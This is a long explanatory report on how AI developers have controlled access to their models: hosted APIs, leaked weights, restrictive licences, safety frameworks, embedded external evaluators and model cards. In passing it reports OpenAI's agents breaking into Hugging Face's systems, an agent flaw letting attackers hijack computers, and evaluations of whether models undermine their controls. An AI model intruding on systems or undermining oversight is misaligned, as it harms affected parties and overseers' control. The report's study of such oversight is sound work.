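In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues expected that someone would eventually build a public API for generating text at scale. They called this a substantial threat because an easy interface would let unskilled people misuse a model. Seven months later OpenAI launched such an API itself, for GPT-3. To prevent such misuse, according to *OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 2020), the company admitted only approved customers, reviewed each application before it went live, and cut off anyone who used the model for spam, harassment or deception. It was most suspicious of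 applications that let people generate unlimited text on any subject.

Shevlane turned this arrangement into a general theory of structured access, which requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could turn away people who want diagnoses instead of removing medical text from the training data. The other controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around those limits. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, because he considers model size a very imprecise way to control use and because users could alter the versions they downloaded.

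Shevlane argued that developers cannot allow good uses of a model while preventing bad ones just by choosing carefully which information to publish. Instructions for building a model are equally useful for good and bad purposes, so a user knows either too little to use the model at all or enough to do anything with it. Hosted access avoids this by letting people use the model without learning how to recreate it. Shevlane also considered models that run on a user's own computer. Researchers had tried encrypting the weights, disguising a model's structure, and designing models that stop working when someone changes their weights, but he thought that controlling software on someone else's machine would always be difficult.

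People can also copy a hosted model, though more slowly, by asking it many questions and training an imitation on the answers. Shevlane suggested limiting how many questions each user could ask. This makes copying slower and more expensive, but it also inconveniences honest customers, so a company that charges for use has reason to set the limit high.

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations for model providers. The three companies wanted providers to ban harmful uses and enforce the ban with content filters, rate limits, monitoring and approval of applications. They also recommended testing models thoroughly, training them with human feedback to behave more safely, publishing their known weaknesses, and treating the people who review model outputs with respect. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the document. Meta was not among the companies quoted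 in support.

The three companies hoped their advice would also be useful to developers who published weights. Some of it was, including the advice on testing and documentation. But rate limits, monitoring and approval all require the developer to run the model on its own servers, so only developers that offered hosted access could follow the advice on enforcement.

Restricted release became more common after GPT-2, according to Solaiman's survey of generative models released between 2018 and 2022. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly open, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed. Google and DeepMind often gave outsiders no access at all, as with Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, selling hosted access became the usual business of the leading companies,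 including Google, so Google's models became easier for outsiders to use.

### Safety or money?

OpenAI said it chose an API over publishing the weights because selling access would pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run such large models themselves, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. In September 2020 it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, as OpenAI (2020) announced in *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft*. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the API with the text generator that OpenAI had once withheld for fear of misuse.

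The order of OpenAI's list, which put money first and misuse last, is weak evidence of its priorities. Its caution sometimes cost it money, which suggests that it was not interested only in sales. OpenAI started with a private test although tens of thousands of people applied, and its reviews delayed paying customers. It also tried to stop customers from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3, though according to Shevlane it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions.

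Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot, to the general public. The company had a reasonable defence, since it had monitored two years of real use and had trained ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. It had also found by 2022 that basic safety research made its models more useful to customers, so its safety and commercial motives often favoured the same work. But the change shows that hosted access guarantees little, because the company that sets and enforces the rules can relax them whenever it likes.

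The commercial motive also explains why hosted access spread without any agreement between companies. Those that sold access already had a reason not to give the weights away. Meta, which earns its money mainly from advertising, had much less to lose by releasing them. This limits how far anyone can rely on hosted access for safety, because it is most dependable among companies that would have chosen it anyway.

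Critics objected that structured access concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it, but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. It also doesn't necessarily help the weak. For example, making handcuffs widely available mostly helps the police, who have legal authority to use them, and an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. These are good reasons not to assume that open models spread power evenly, but they don't show that companies should control access. Shevlane accepted this, and wanted governments or independent bodies to set the rules. He also proposed a shared platform where experts would decide who could use which models. The review board proposed at Stanford in 2022 would have made some of these decisions for researchers, but companies kept the decisions to themselves.

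### Weights for approved users

Other developers looked for a compromise between hosting a model and giving it to everyone. In 2022 and early 2023 they tried several.

| Date | Model | Developer | Who could get the weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, language model | Meta | Researchers who applied, for non-commercial work | No leak became widely known |
| July 2022 | BLOOM, language model | BigScience | Anyone, under a licence restricting use | The weights circulated freely, as intended |
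| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, image generator | Stability AI | Approved researchers at first, then anyone | The weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began |
| February 2023 | LLaMA, language model | Meta | Researchers who applied, for non-commercial work | The weights leaked about a week later |

Stability AI had already intended to publish Stable Diffusion soon, and did so within days of the leak. The leak therefore did little to reduce the public's protection, but it disrupted the staged release because Stability AI no longer controlled when the next stage began. The leak is also weak evidence against hosted access, because Stability AI was giving the weights to researchers while it hosted the model, and a researcher's copy is a more likely source than the hosted service.

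Meta had not announced any plan to release LLaMA to the public. It reviewed applications case by case and let approved researchers download the weights. About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and other people copied them faster than Meta could have the copies removed. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence.

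Meta had used much the same procedure for OPT-175B without a comparable scandal. The difference probably has more to do with the models than with the people who applied. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes, and running it required a set of expensive processors, so few people could have used a stolen copy. The smallest LLaMA model had seven billion weights and took up about 14 gigabytes, and hobbyists soon compressed it enough to run on a laptop. LLaMA was also capable enough to be worth stealing. According to Meta, the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests.

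Applications and promises also become less protective as the number of approved people grows. Suppose a developer sends its weights to 1,000 researchers, each with a 1-in-500 chance of passing them on. The chance that at least one does is about 86%, and one leak is enough to defeat the restriction. If the developer instead gives them hosted access and two break the rules, it can close those two accounts.

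Solaiman adds that researchers often share within their own circles, and that a developer can't tell whether an approved user has lent out a password or sent the files to a friend. She still considers an application process better than nothing, since it creates some obstacles. That is a fair defence if the aim is to slow a model's spread for a few weeks, but an application form could not keep LLaMA within a defined group indefinitely, as Meta wanted.

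GPT-3 had far more users than LLaMA had approved researchers, yet its weights did not leak publicly. OpenAI never gave customers the weights, so they had no copy to leak. Someone could still steal a hosted model's weights, or a dishonest employee could leak them, but a developer can guard its own servers and staff much more closely than it can guard hundreds of universities. Hosted access doesn't stop another developer from releasing the weights of an equivalent model.

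### Licences that restrict use

BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but tried to restrict how they used it. The more than 1,000 researchers who built the model wanted anyone to be able to study it, so they published the weights. The licence prohibits certain uses, including giving medical advice, predicting crimes for the police, and spreading falsehoods to harm people. Anyone who passes on a modified version must impose the same restrictions. Stability AI used a similar licence for Stable Diffusion.

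There is no well-known case of either developer taking a user to court for breaking these restrictions. Private warnings may have had some effect, but they would leave little public evidence. Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA because of unauthorised copying, not because of a harmful use.

The lack of enforcement is not surprising, because a developer has to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and persuade a court that the licence binds them. The developer can't see what people do with weights on their own computers, and spammers don't usually disclose which model they used. Most such licences also depend on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether it protects weights. BigScience was a temporary research project, so it was badly placed to pursue anyone. OpenAI, by contrast, can close an account within minutes without going to court.

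Such licences may still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. A hospital supplier would hesitate to build a diagnostic product on BLOOM. But the people BigScience most needed to stop, such as those running disinformation campaigns, were the least likely to care about the licence's terms.

### Companies write their own rules

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes their shared commitments. Companies commit to testing their models for abilities that could cause severe harm, and to adding protections as those abilities grow. The protections include limits on how people can use the model and stronger security around the weights.

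This approach avoids one of the mistakes of 2019 because companies judge a model's danger by testing what it can do, not by its size. It also applies before release, when someone could already steal a dangerous model. In a sense the companies followed the recommendation in OpenAI's 2019 report to build frameworks for weighing risks, though each company wrote its own.

Governments then tried to make the practice widespread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, as Tech Monitor reported, to stop developing a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. No publication norm from 2019 to 2022 was as demanding. Partnership on AI had wanted researchers to discuss harm and conferences to withhold some papers, but it had not asked companies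 to abandon a product.

The promise was voluntary, though. Yoshua Bengio, who was leading an international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but thought it would need formal regulation behind it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Each company decides for itself how much risk is too much, runs many of the tests, and can rewrite its framework later. A company that decided to stop would also have to do so while its competitors continued, the defector problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described in 2019.

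Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20, but METR counts only 12 companies that have published a framework, so at least eight signatories have not done the easiest part of what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists most of the best-known American developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with smaller companies such as Cohere and South Korea's Naver. Meta's inclusion matters because it had published the weights of its Llama models. Monitoring and closing accounts cannot protect a model once its weights are public, so such a company's framework has to rely mainly on the decision whether to publish them.

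The Seoul commitments are still voluntary in 2026, but a California law that took effect in January requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines. The companies still choose how dangerous a model must be before they would hold it back.

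## Did outside researchers and auditors get access to the models?

By December 2026 outsiders had much more access to the leading foundation models than they had in 2019, but the companies still set the terms. Anyone could use most of these models through an app or an API, government institutes had tested some of them before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. Nobody seems to have created the review board that researchers at Stanford proposed in 2022.

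### A board to review research requests

Liang and colleagues thought it was a problem that each developer decided alone who could study its models. One careless developer could do a lot of harm, and developers that didn't share what they learned would repeat each other's mistakes. Their proposal covered only access for research, not products or tests on customers.

Under the scheme Liang and colleagues proposed, a developer first chooses what to release. It can run a test on a researcher's behalf, open an API or hand over the weights. It can also provide the means to build a similar model, such as training code, data and computing power. The developer then chooses who gets access, usually trusted colleagues first, then approved applicants, then the general public. Liang and colleagues wanted developers to widen access only after there had been time for analysis and the model had met a safety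 standard. They also wanted developers to maintain a release as they would software, with researchers reporting faults publicly and the developer telling them when it changed or retired a model.

The board would have applied this scheme to one request at a time. Suppose a company has a language model that the public can't use and posts a call for research on safety in languages other than English. A researcher in Nairobi wants to know whether the model gives dangerous advice about medicines more often in Swahili than in English, and whether further training would close the gap. The researcher sends the board a two- or three-page proposal, asking for 20,000 answers (2,000 questions in two languages, five attempts each) and permission to train the model further. The researcher also includes early results from a smaller open-weight model and promises to keep the most harmful questions private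 until the company has dealt with them.

The board's chairs send the proposal to three reviewers, the minimum, one of whom represents the company. The reviewers judge its scientific merit, its importance and its plan for avoiding harm, and can question the researcher. The two outside reviewers are in favour, but the company's reviewer doesn't want to send the weights to Nairobi. They agree on a compromise that Liang and colleagues had suggested, in which the weights stay on the company's servers and the researcher works on them there. The chairs recommend approval.

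The company then makes the final decision. It can still refuse, perhaps because a bad result would embarrass it just before a launch, but other researchers would learn that it had overruled the board. If it agrees, the researcher gets access and the next company to receive a similar request has a precedent. Liang and colleagues expected shared norms to develop from many such decisions, which would have required many developers to use the same board.

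### Why developers had little reason to join

There seems to be no public record of the board having members, calling for proposals or making a decision. Liang and colleagues had warned that developers, researchers and board members would need strong incentives to take part. They named benefits for developers, researchers and the general public, but none for the board members, who would have done the reviewing.

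The board was supposed to give developers trusted advice, a way to ask outsiders for help, and relief from having to set the rules for release alone. But developers could get outside help without it. Microsoft had a programme for academics, which Liang and colleagues used as their model for the call for proposals, and OpenAI and Anthropic later gave API credits to researchers who applied directly. A company that runs its own programme also never has to explain publicly why it overruled a reviewer. The board would not have relieved a company of much responsibility either, because the company kept the final decision. If an approved researcher had leaked the weights, people would have blamed the company, as they blamed Meta when LLaMA leaked.

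As hosted access and open-weight models spread, researchers also needed the board less. In 2026 the researcher in Nairobi could run the Swahili test on a closed model with a credit card and try the further training on an open-weight model, without asking anyone for permission. A board could still have helped researchers study unreleased models, training data, or the weights of the best closed models, but companies least wanted to share these.

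Liang's own group soon found another way to compare models, testing 30 of them from 12 organisations for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, published in November 2022. Anthropic and Microsoft let the group test models that the public couldn't use, but Google's largest language model, PaLM, was missing. So a well-connected university could arrange access with individual companies, but they could stay out without giving a reason.

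### Testing without permission

Hosted access created a new difficulty for independent researchers, because developers may close their accounts for testing a model's safety. Someone who tests whether a model will explain how to make a weapon looks very much like someone who wants to make one. In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, including Liang and Bommasani, published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asked companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and responsibly reporting what they found. Several hundred people signed a letter in support.

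Longpre and colleagues considered the companies' researcher programmes a poor substitute because the programmes had too little money, reached too narrow a group and depended on companies' interests. A company that chooses which researchers get access can leave out its most hostile critics. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers would not need approval in advance, as they would have under the review board, but they would have to show that they had followed the rules if a company objected.

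The call had limited success. Some companies promise not to sue people who report faults through their bug bounty programs, but the promises apply only to what each program covers. No general legal protection for testing AI models seems to have followed.

### What became of the audit proposals of 2020?

Four of the ten measures that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 dealt directly with outsiders: third-party audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared incident records, and computing power for academics. All four exist in some form in 2026.

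"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) called for auditors who could see confidential material and tell the public whether a company's claims were true. It left open who should pay them and proposed a task force to work that out. The nearest equivalents in 2026 are the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI under private agreements, mostly without pay from the companies. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, evidently didn't think this was enough, since he launched an institute in January 2026 to promote audits of AI companies.

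Bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws, an idea Brundage and colleagues borrowed from computer security. Twitter tried one for bias in 2021, and the winner showed that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Developers of foundation models have mostly offered narrower bounties. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for methods that reliably got around its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a method that defeated its protections against biological misuse. These schemes give companies cheap help with dangers they already worry about, but give outsiders little reason to look for bias or unforeseen dangers.

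Companies have a reason not to share incidents, because the first to do so looks worse than its competitors. Partnership on AI launched a public incident database in November 2020, but it relies largely on news reports and so misses most of what happens inside companies. The California law that took effect in January 2026 comes closer to solving the problem. It requires all of the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, so none looks worse for reporting first. However, the state can keep the reports themselves confidential.

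Academics got some computing power too. In January 2024 the US government opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and access to models. A government task force had estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the pilot started with far less. It relied partly on donations from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Donated credits help academics check what companies claim, which was the aim in 2020, but they also give the companies some influence over how much checking academics can do.

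### Government testers

Government testers got some of the best access of any outsiders, though none of the proposals of 2019 to 2022 gave them a large role. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States set up a similar institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within its standards agency. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, and then OpenAI's o1.

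Government testers have a clear advantage over academics because they can work with secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. They have also found faults that companies had missed. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other tricks to take control of the computer and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and that it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

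That is better evidence for outside access than any of the GPT-2 partnerships produced, because a finding led directly to a change. But the company had a strong interest in fixing a security hole in its own product, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if testers found a reason to cancel a release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institutes had no power to stop a release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

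For several years private evaluators had even less to rely on. Companies had let METR test some models before release and had given it free computing credits and some non-public access, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described these as trials, with no formal arrangements or promises of access. In February and March 2026 METR ran a larger trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR study its most capable internal models, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

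Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model working inside the company can do damage months before the public sees it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models. The problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch it.

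In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team of six from METR had started work. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

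OpenAI's programme, which it announced a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It has four assessors, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
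- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees, at least about its own project, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the agreed models and documents, though Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

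The restrictions on conversation may matter most. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any serious discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

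### Who decides what evaluators publish?

OpenAI's 2019 agreement with its GPT-2 partners is a useful comparison because OpenAI published a generic version with the report by Solaiman and colleagues. Partners could use the model only for non-commercial research. They had to send OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication, and OpenAI could withhold approval only over safety concerns.

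| Agreement | What the outsiders study | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 partners at OpenAI, 2019 | Unreleased versions of one model | Anything it considers unsafe, after a 30-day review |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | How much AI accelerates the company's research | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Models, incidents and safety practices | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs |
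| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whether models undermine controls | Confidential information, and some of what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Evaluators in 2026 have more freedom to publish their findings than outside researchers had with GPT-2. OpenAI could have blocked an entire GPT-2 paper that it judged unsafe. Anthropic has given up any right to veto METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion from a report was justified. Apollo Research can explain how deletions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand a deletion just because a finding is unfavourable.

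But companies can now delete material for commercial reasons, which the 2019 agreement did not allow. OpenAI had already described GPT-2's design in a paper, so a partner had few secrets to reveal. In 2026 the evaluators see training methods that competitors would want. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies also discussed having their employees watch the evaluators work.

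The best evidence of danger can also be a trade secret, which limits what auditors can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. There might be a good safety reason for this as well as a commercial one. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could not discuss, but they cannot check most of the reasoning.

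Apollo Research faces a similar difficulty with interviews. It can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal, which is fairer than saying nothing. But an employee's warning is most valuable when the company doesn't want to confirm it.

### Can the public trust the evaluators?

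Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that readers who cannot see the evidence themselves should not trust METR's judgment of it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

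The criticism about staff has some support. METR's study of research speed used about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff over eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That many staff can examine one question carefully but can't monitor a whole company.

METR's record partly addresses the doubts about its independence. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

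Gyges makes a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. But a bank supervisor has the legal power to order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can publish its opinion and Anthropic can ignore it. The Stanford board would also have lacked the power to order changes.

### Research on last year's models

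Most outside researchers test whatever models they can get, and by the time their paper appears, the developer has usually released a newer one. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measured this delay in 1,845 publications that tested general-purpose language models. Many of these, especially the earlier ones, come from reviews with a large share of clinical and healthcare studies. The results therefore describe work such as testing whether a chatbot answers medical questions correctly, and are only a rough guide to safety research.

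For each publication, Gabashvili counted the days since the release of the newest model tested. The median was 246 days in 2023, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026 (up to late November). In 2026, the figure was 228 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, and 569 for journal articles. Where Gabashvili could identify a successor to the tested model, 97% of the 2026 publications appeared after the successor's release. A newer model doesn't make the old result wrong, but a hospital choosing a chatbot in 2026 would want results for the models it can buy.

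Slow journals explain only part of this. Among journal articles with usable dates, the median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. For 81% of the articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. Lack of access is unlikely to be the main cause either, since researchers could use many of these models through an app or an API soon after release. Planning, funding, testing and writing all take time, and so does being rejected by another journal first. The Stanford board would have added another review at the beginning.

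METR published its study of research speed on 5 November 2026, a week after its staff finished work at Anthropic.

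## Did model cards make developers more open?

Model cards became normal practice, but they did not make the leading developers open about how they build their models. Nearly all of the most downloaded open-weight models have a card, though many contain little about the model's weaknesses. Some of the largest companies have moved on to system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. These contain far more about dangerous abilities than any 2019 card, but less about training data than OpenAI published for GPT-2.

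### What the cards were meant to fix

In 2018, a company buying an AI model usually could not find out which people it would work poorly for. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made far more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues complained that people kept learning about such errors only after companies had deployed the models.

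A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance for one group. Suppose a face detector works for 99% of lighter-skinned people and 70% of darker-skinned people. If nine in ten of the test photographs show lighter-skinned people, the developer can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted model cards to report results for each group and for combinations of groups. They explained why combinations matter with a failed discrimination lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The women the company hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men who worked in its factories. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women, because it hired many women and many Black people.

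The proposed card has nine parts. It opens with basic details of the model, followed by its intended uses and the uses to avoid. The developer then lists the factors that might affect performance, such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph, and explains how it measured performance and on what data. The remaining parts cover the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and any other warnings.

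Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards. The first was for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues thought the model might still suit an application that picks out fun moments from a photo album, but warned against using it to judge emotions. The second card was for a model that rates how toxic a comment is. An early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one did much better, which is why they wanted a new card with every release.

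*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed similar documents for training data. The people assembling a dataset answer questions about why they are making it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. They are supposed to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. Mitchell and colleagues suggested attaching a datasheet to each model card.

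### What the format took for granted

Both example models did one job, but a foundation model can be used for many, and its developer can only guess what people will do with it. OpenAI published a card for GPT-2 in 2019, and Hugging Face's later card for the same model, *GPT-2 XL*, quotes it at length. OpenAI expected the main users to be researchers and thought other people might use GPT-2 for writing help, fiction or games. It did not support uses that "require the generated text to be true", but people now routinely ask GPT-2's successors about health and taxes.

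Results by group are also harder to define when a model has no fixed task. The smile detector's results can be grouped by who is in the photograph. A chatbot might treat users differently according to their dialect, describe some groups unfairly, or give a manager biased advice about a job applicant who never uses it. Each of these problems needs its own test, and no developer can test for all of them.

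A model card also describes a model on its own, while the public mostly uses products that combine a model with filters, instructions and tools. The same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

Model cards depended most of all on developers' willingness to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training methods. If a company could not describe its training data in full, they wanted at least the basic proportions of different groups in the data. They hoped that companies would publish cards because customers would want to compare models. They conceded that a card is only as reliable as whoever writes it, and also recommended outside audits.

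### Who filled in the cards?

Hugging Face made the card part of every model's page. *What's documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough early count, covered all 74,970 models on the platform in October 2022. (Percy Liang, who helped propose the review board, is a different person.) About 43% of the models (32,111) had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords to work out which parts its author had filled in.

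| Part of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which they already knew, rather than how well it worked or where it failed. When they reported test results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test, a practice model cards were supposed to end. Few cards had a section on environmental impact, and about 85% of those sections came from tools that build models and write part of the card automatically. This suggests that automation is an easy way to get a section filled in, at least when software can measure the answer.

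Liang, Rajani and colleagues also tested whether adding a model card affects downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. Downloads rose moderately for the models with new cards. This gives some support to the hope that users would reward documentation, though three weeks is a short period and people may download a model without reading about its limits.

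Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so lack of time is a poor excuse for publishing nothing about a popular model. But that time covers only writing down what somebody already knows, and testing a model on several groups of people takes much longer.

More models have cards now. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, or about 1.25 million. The average card had grown from 191 words in the 2022 data to 436, but half had 238 words or fewer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a card.

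Estimates of how many cards cover safety vary widely. Chae and colleagues found something about safety for 75% of their 500 models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found training datasets for 39%, limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. The models in this larger group are more obscure, which explains part of the difference. The tool also extracts separate fields of data, so it can miss a warning in the middle of a paragraph. It found a meaningful description for only 211 models, probably more because of the tool's limits than because the cards lacked descriptions.

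Studies of model cards have found partial disclosure. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 cards for popular models had a section on intended use, limits, risks or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 cards covered the model's design and test scores. Many also mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but few in any depth. Chae and colleagues object to stock warnings such as "may generate harmful content" because readers don't learn how the developer tested the model or when it fails.

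Public demand does not seem to produce good model cards. Among the 500 models in Chae's study, a model's popularity had almost no relationship with how much its card covered risks. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google using many more safety-related terms than those for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) had already found that the most popular models on Hugging Face were no better documented than less popular ones. The top 100 did stand out in the 2022 data, but many of them came with academic papers that already contained most of the material.

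### From model card to system card

OpenAI began publishing system cards in 2022, with its image generator DALL·E 2. The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, changed expectations. It ran to about 60 pages, much of it on what the model would do for someone who wanted to cause harm and how OpenAI had tried to prevent this. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how it had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. Since then, most of the leading companies have also written at length about risks and very little about how they build their models.

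Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, at about 245 pages, shows how far this has gone. The table compares it with what OpenAI published about GPT-2, under the original proposal's headings, some of them combined. OpenAI's card was short, so the GPT-2 column also covers the paper and the report that OpenAI published with the model.

| Heading | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
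|---|---|---|
| Model details | Size and design | Neither size nor design |
| Intended use | Research, writing help, fiction, games | Defensive cybersecurity by selected partners |
| Training data | 40 gigabytes of web pages linked from Reddit, with a list of the 1,000 most common sites | About a page, with no amounts and no list of sources |
| Test results | Scores on standard tests of language prediction | About 15 pages on general abilities |
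| Results by group | A sentence on gender, race and religion in the card, with examples in the report | Overall scores on one test of social bias |
| Ethical considerations and warnings | Advice to study bias before using the model with people | About 40 pages on weapons, autonomy and hacking, 90 on the model's behaviour and 40 on its possible welfare |

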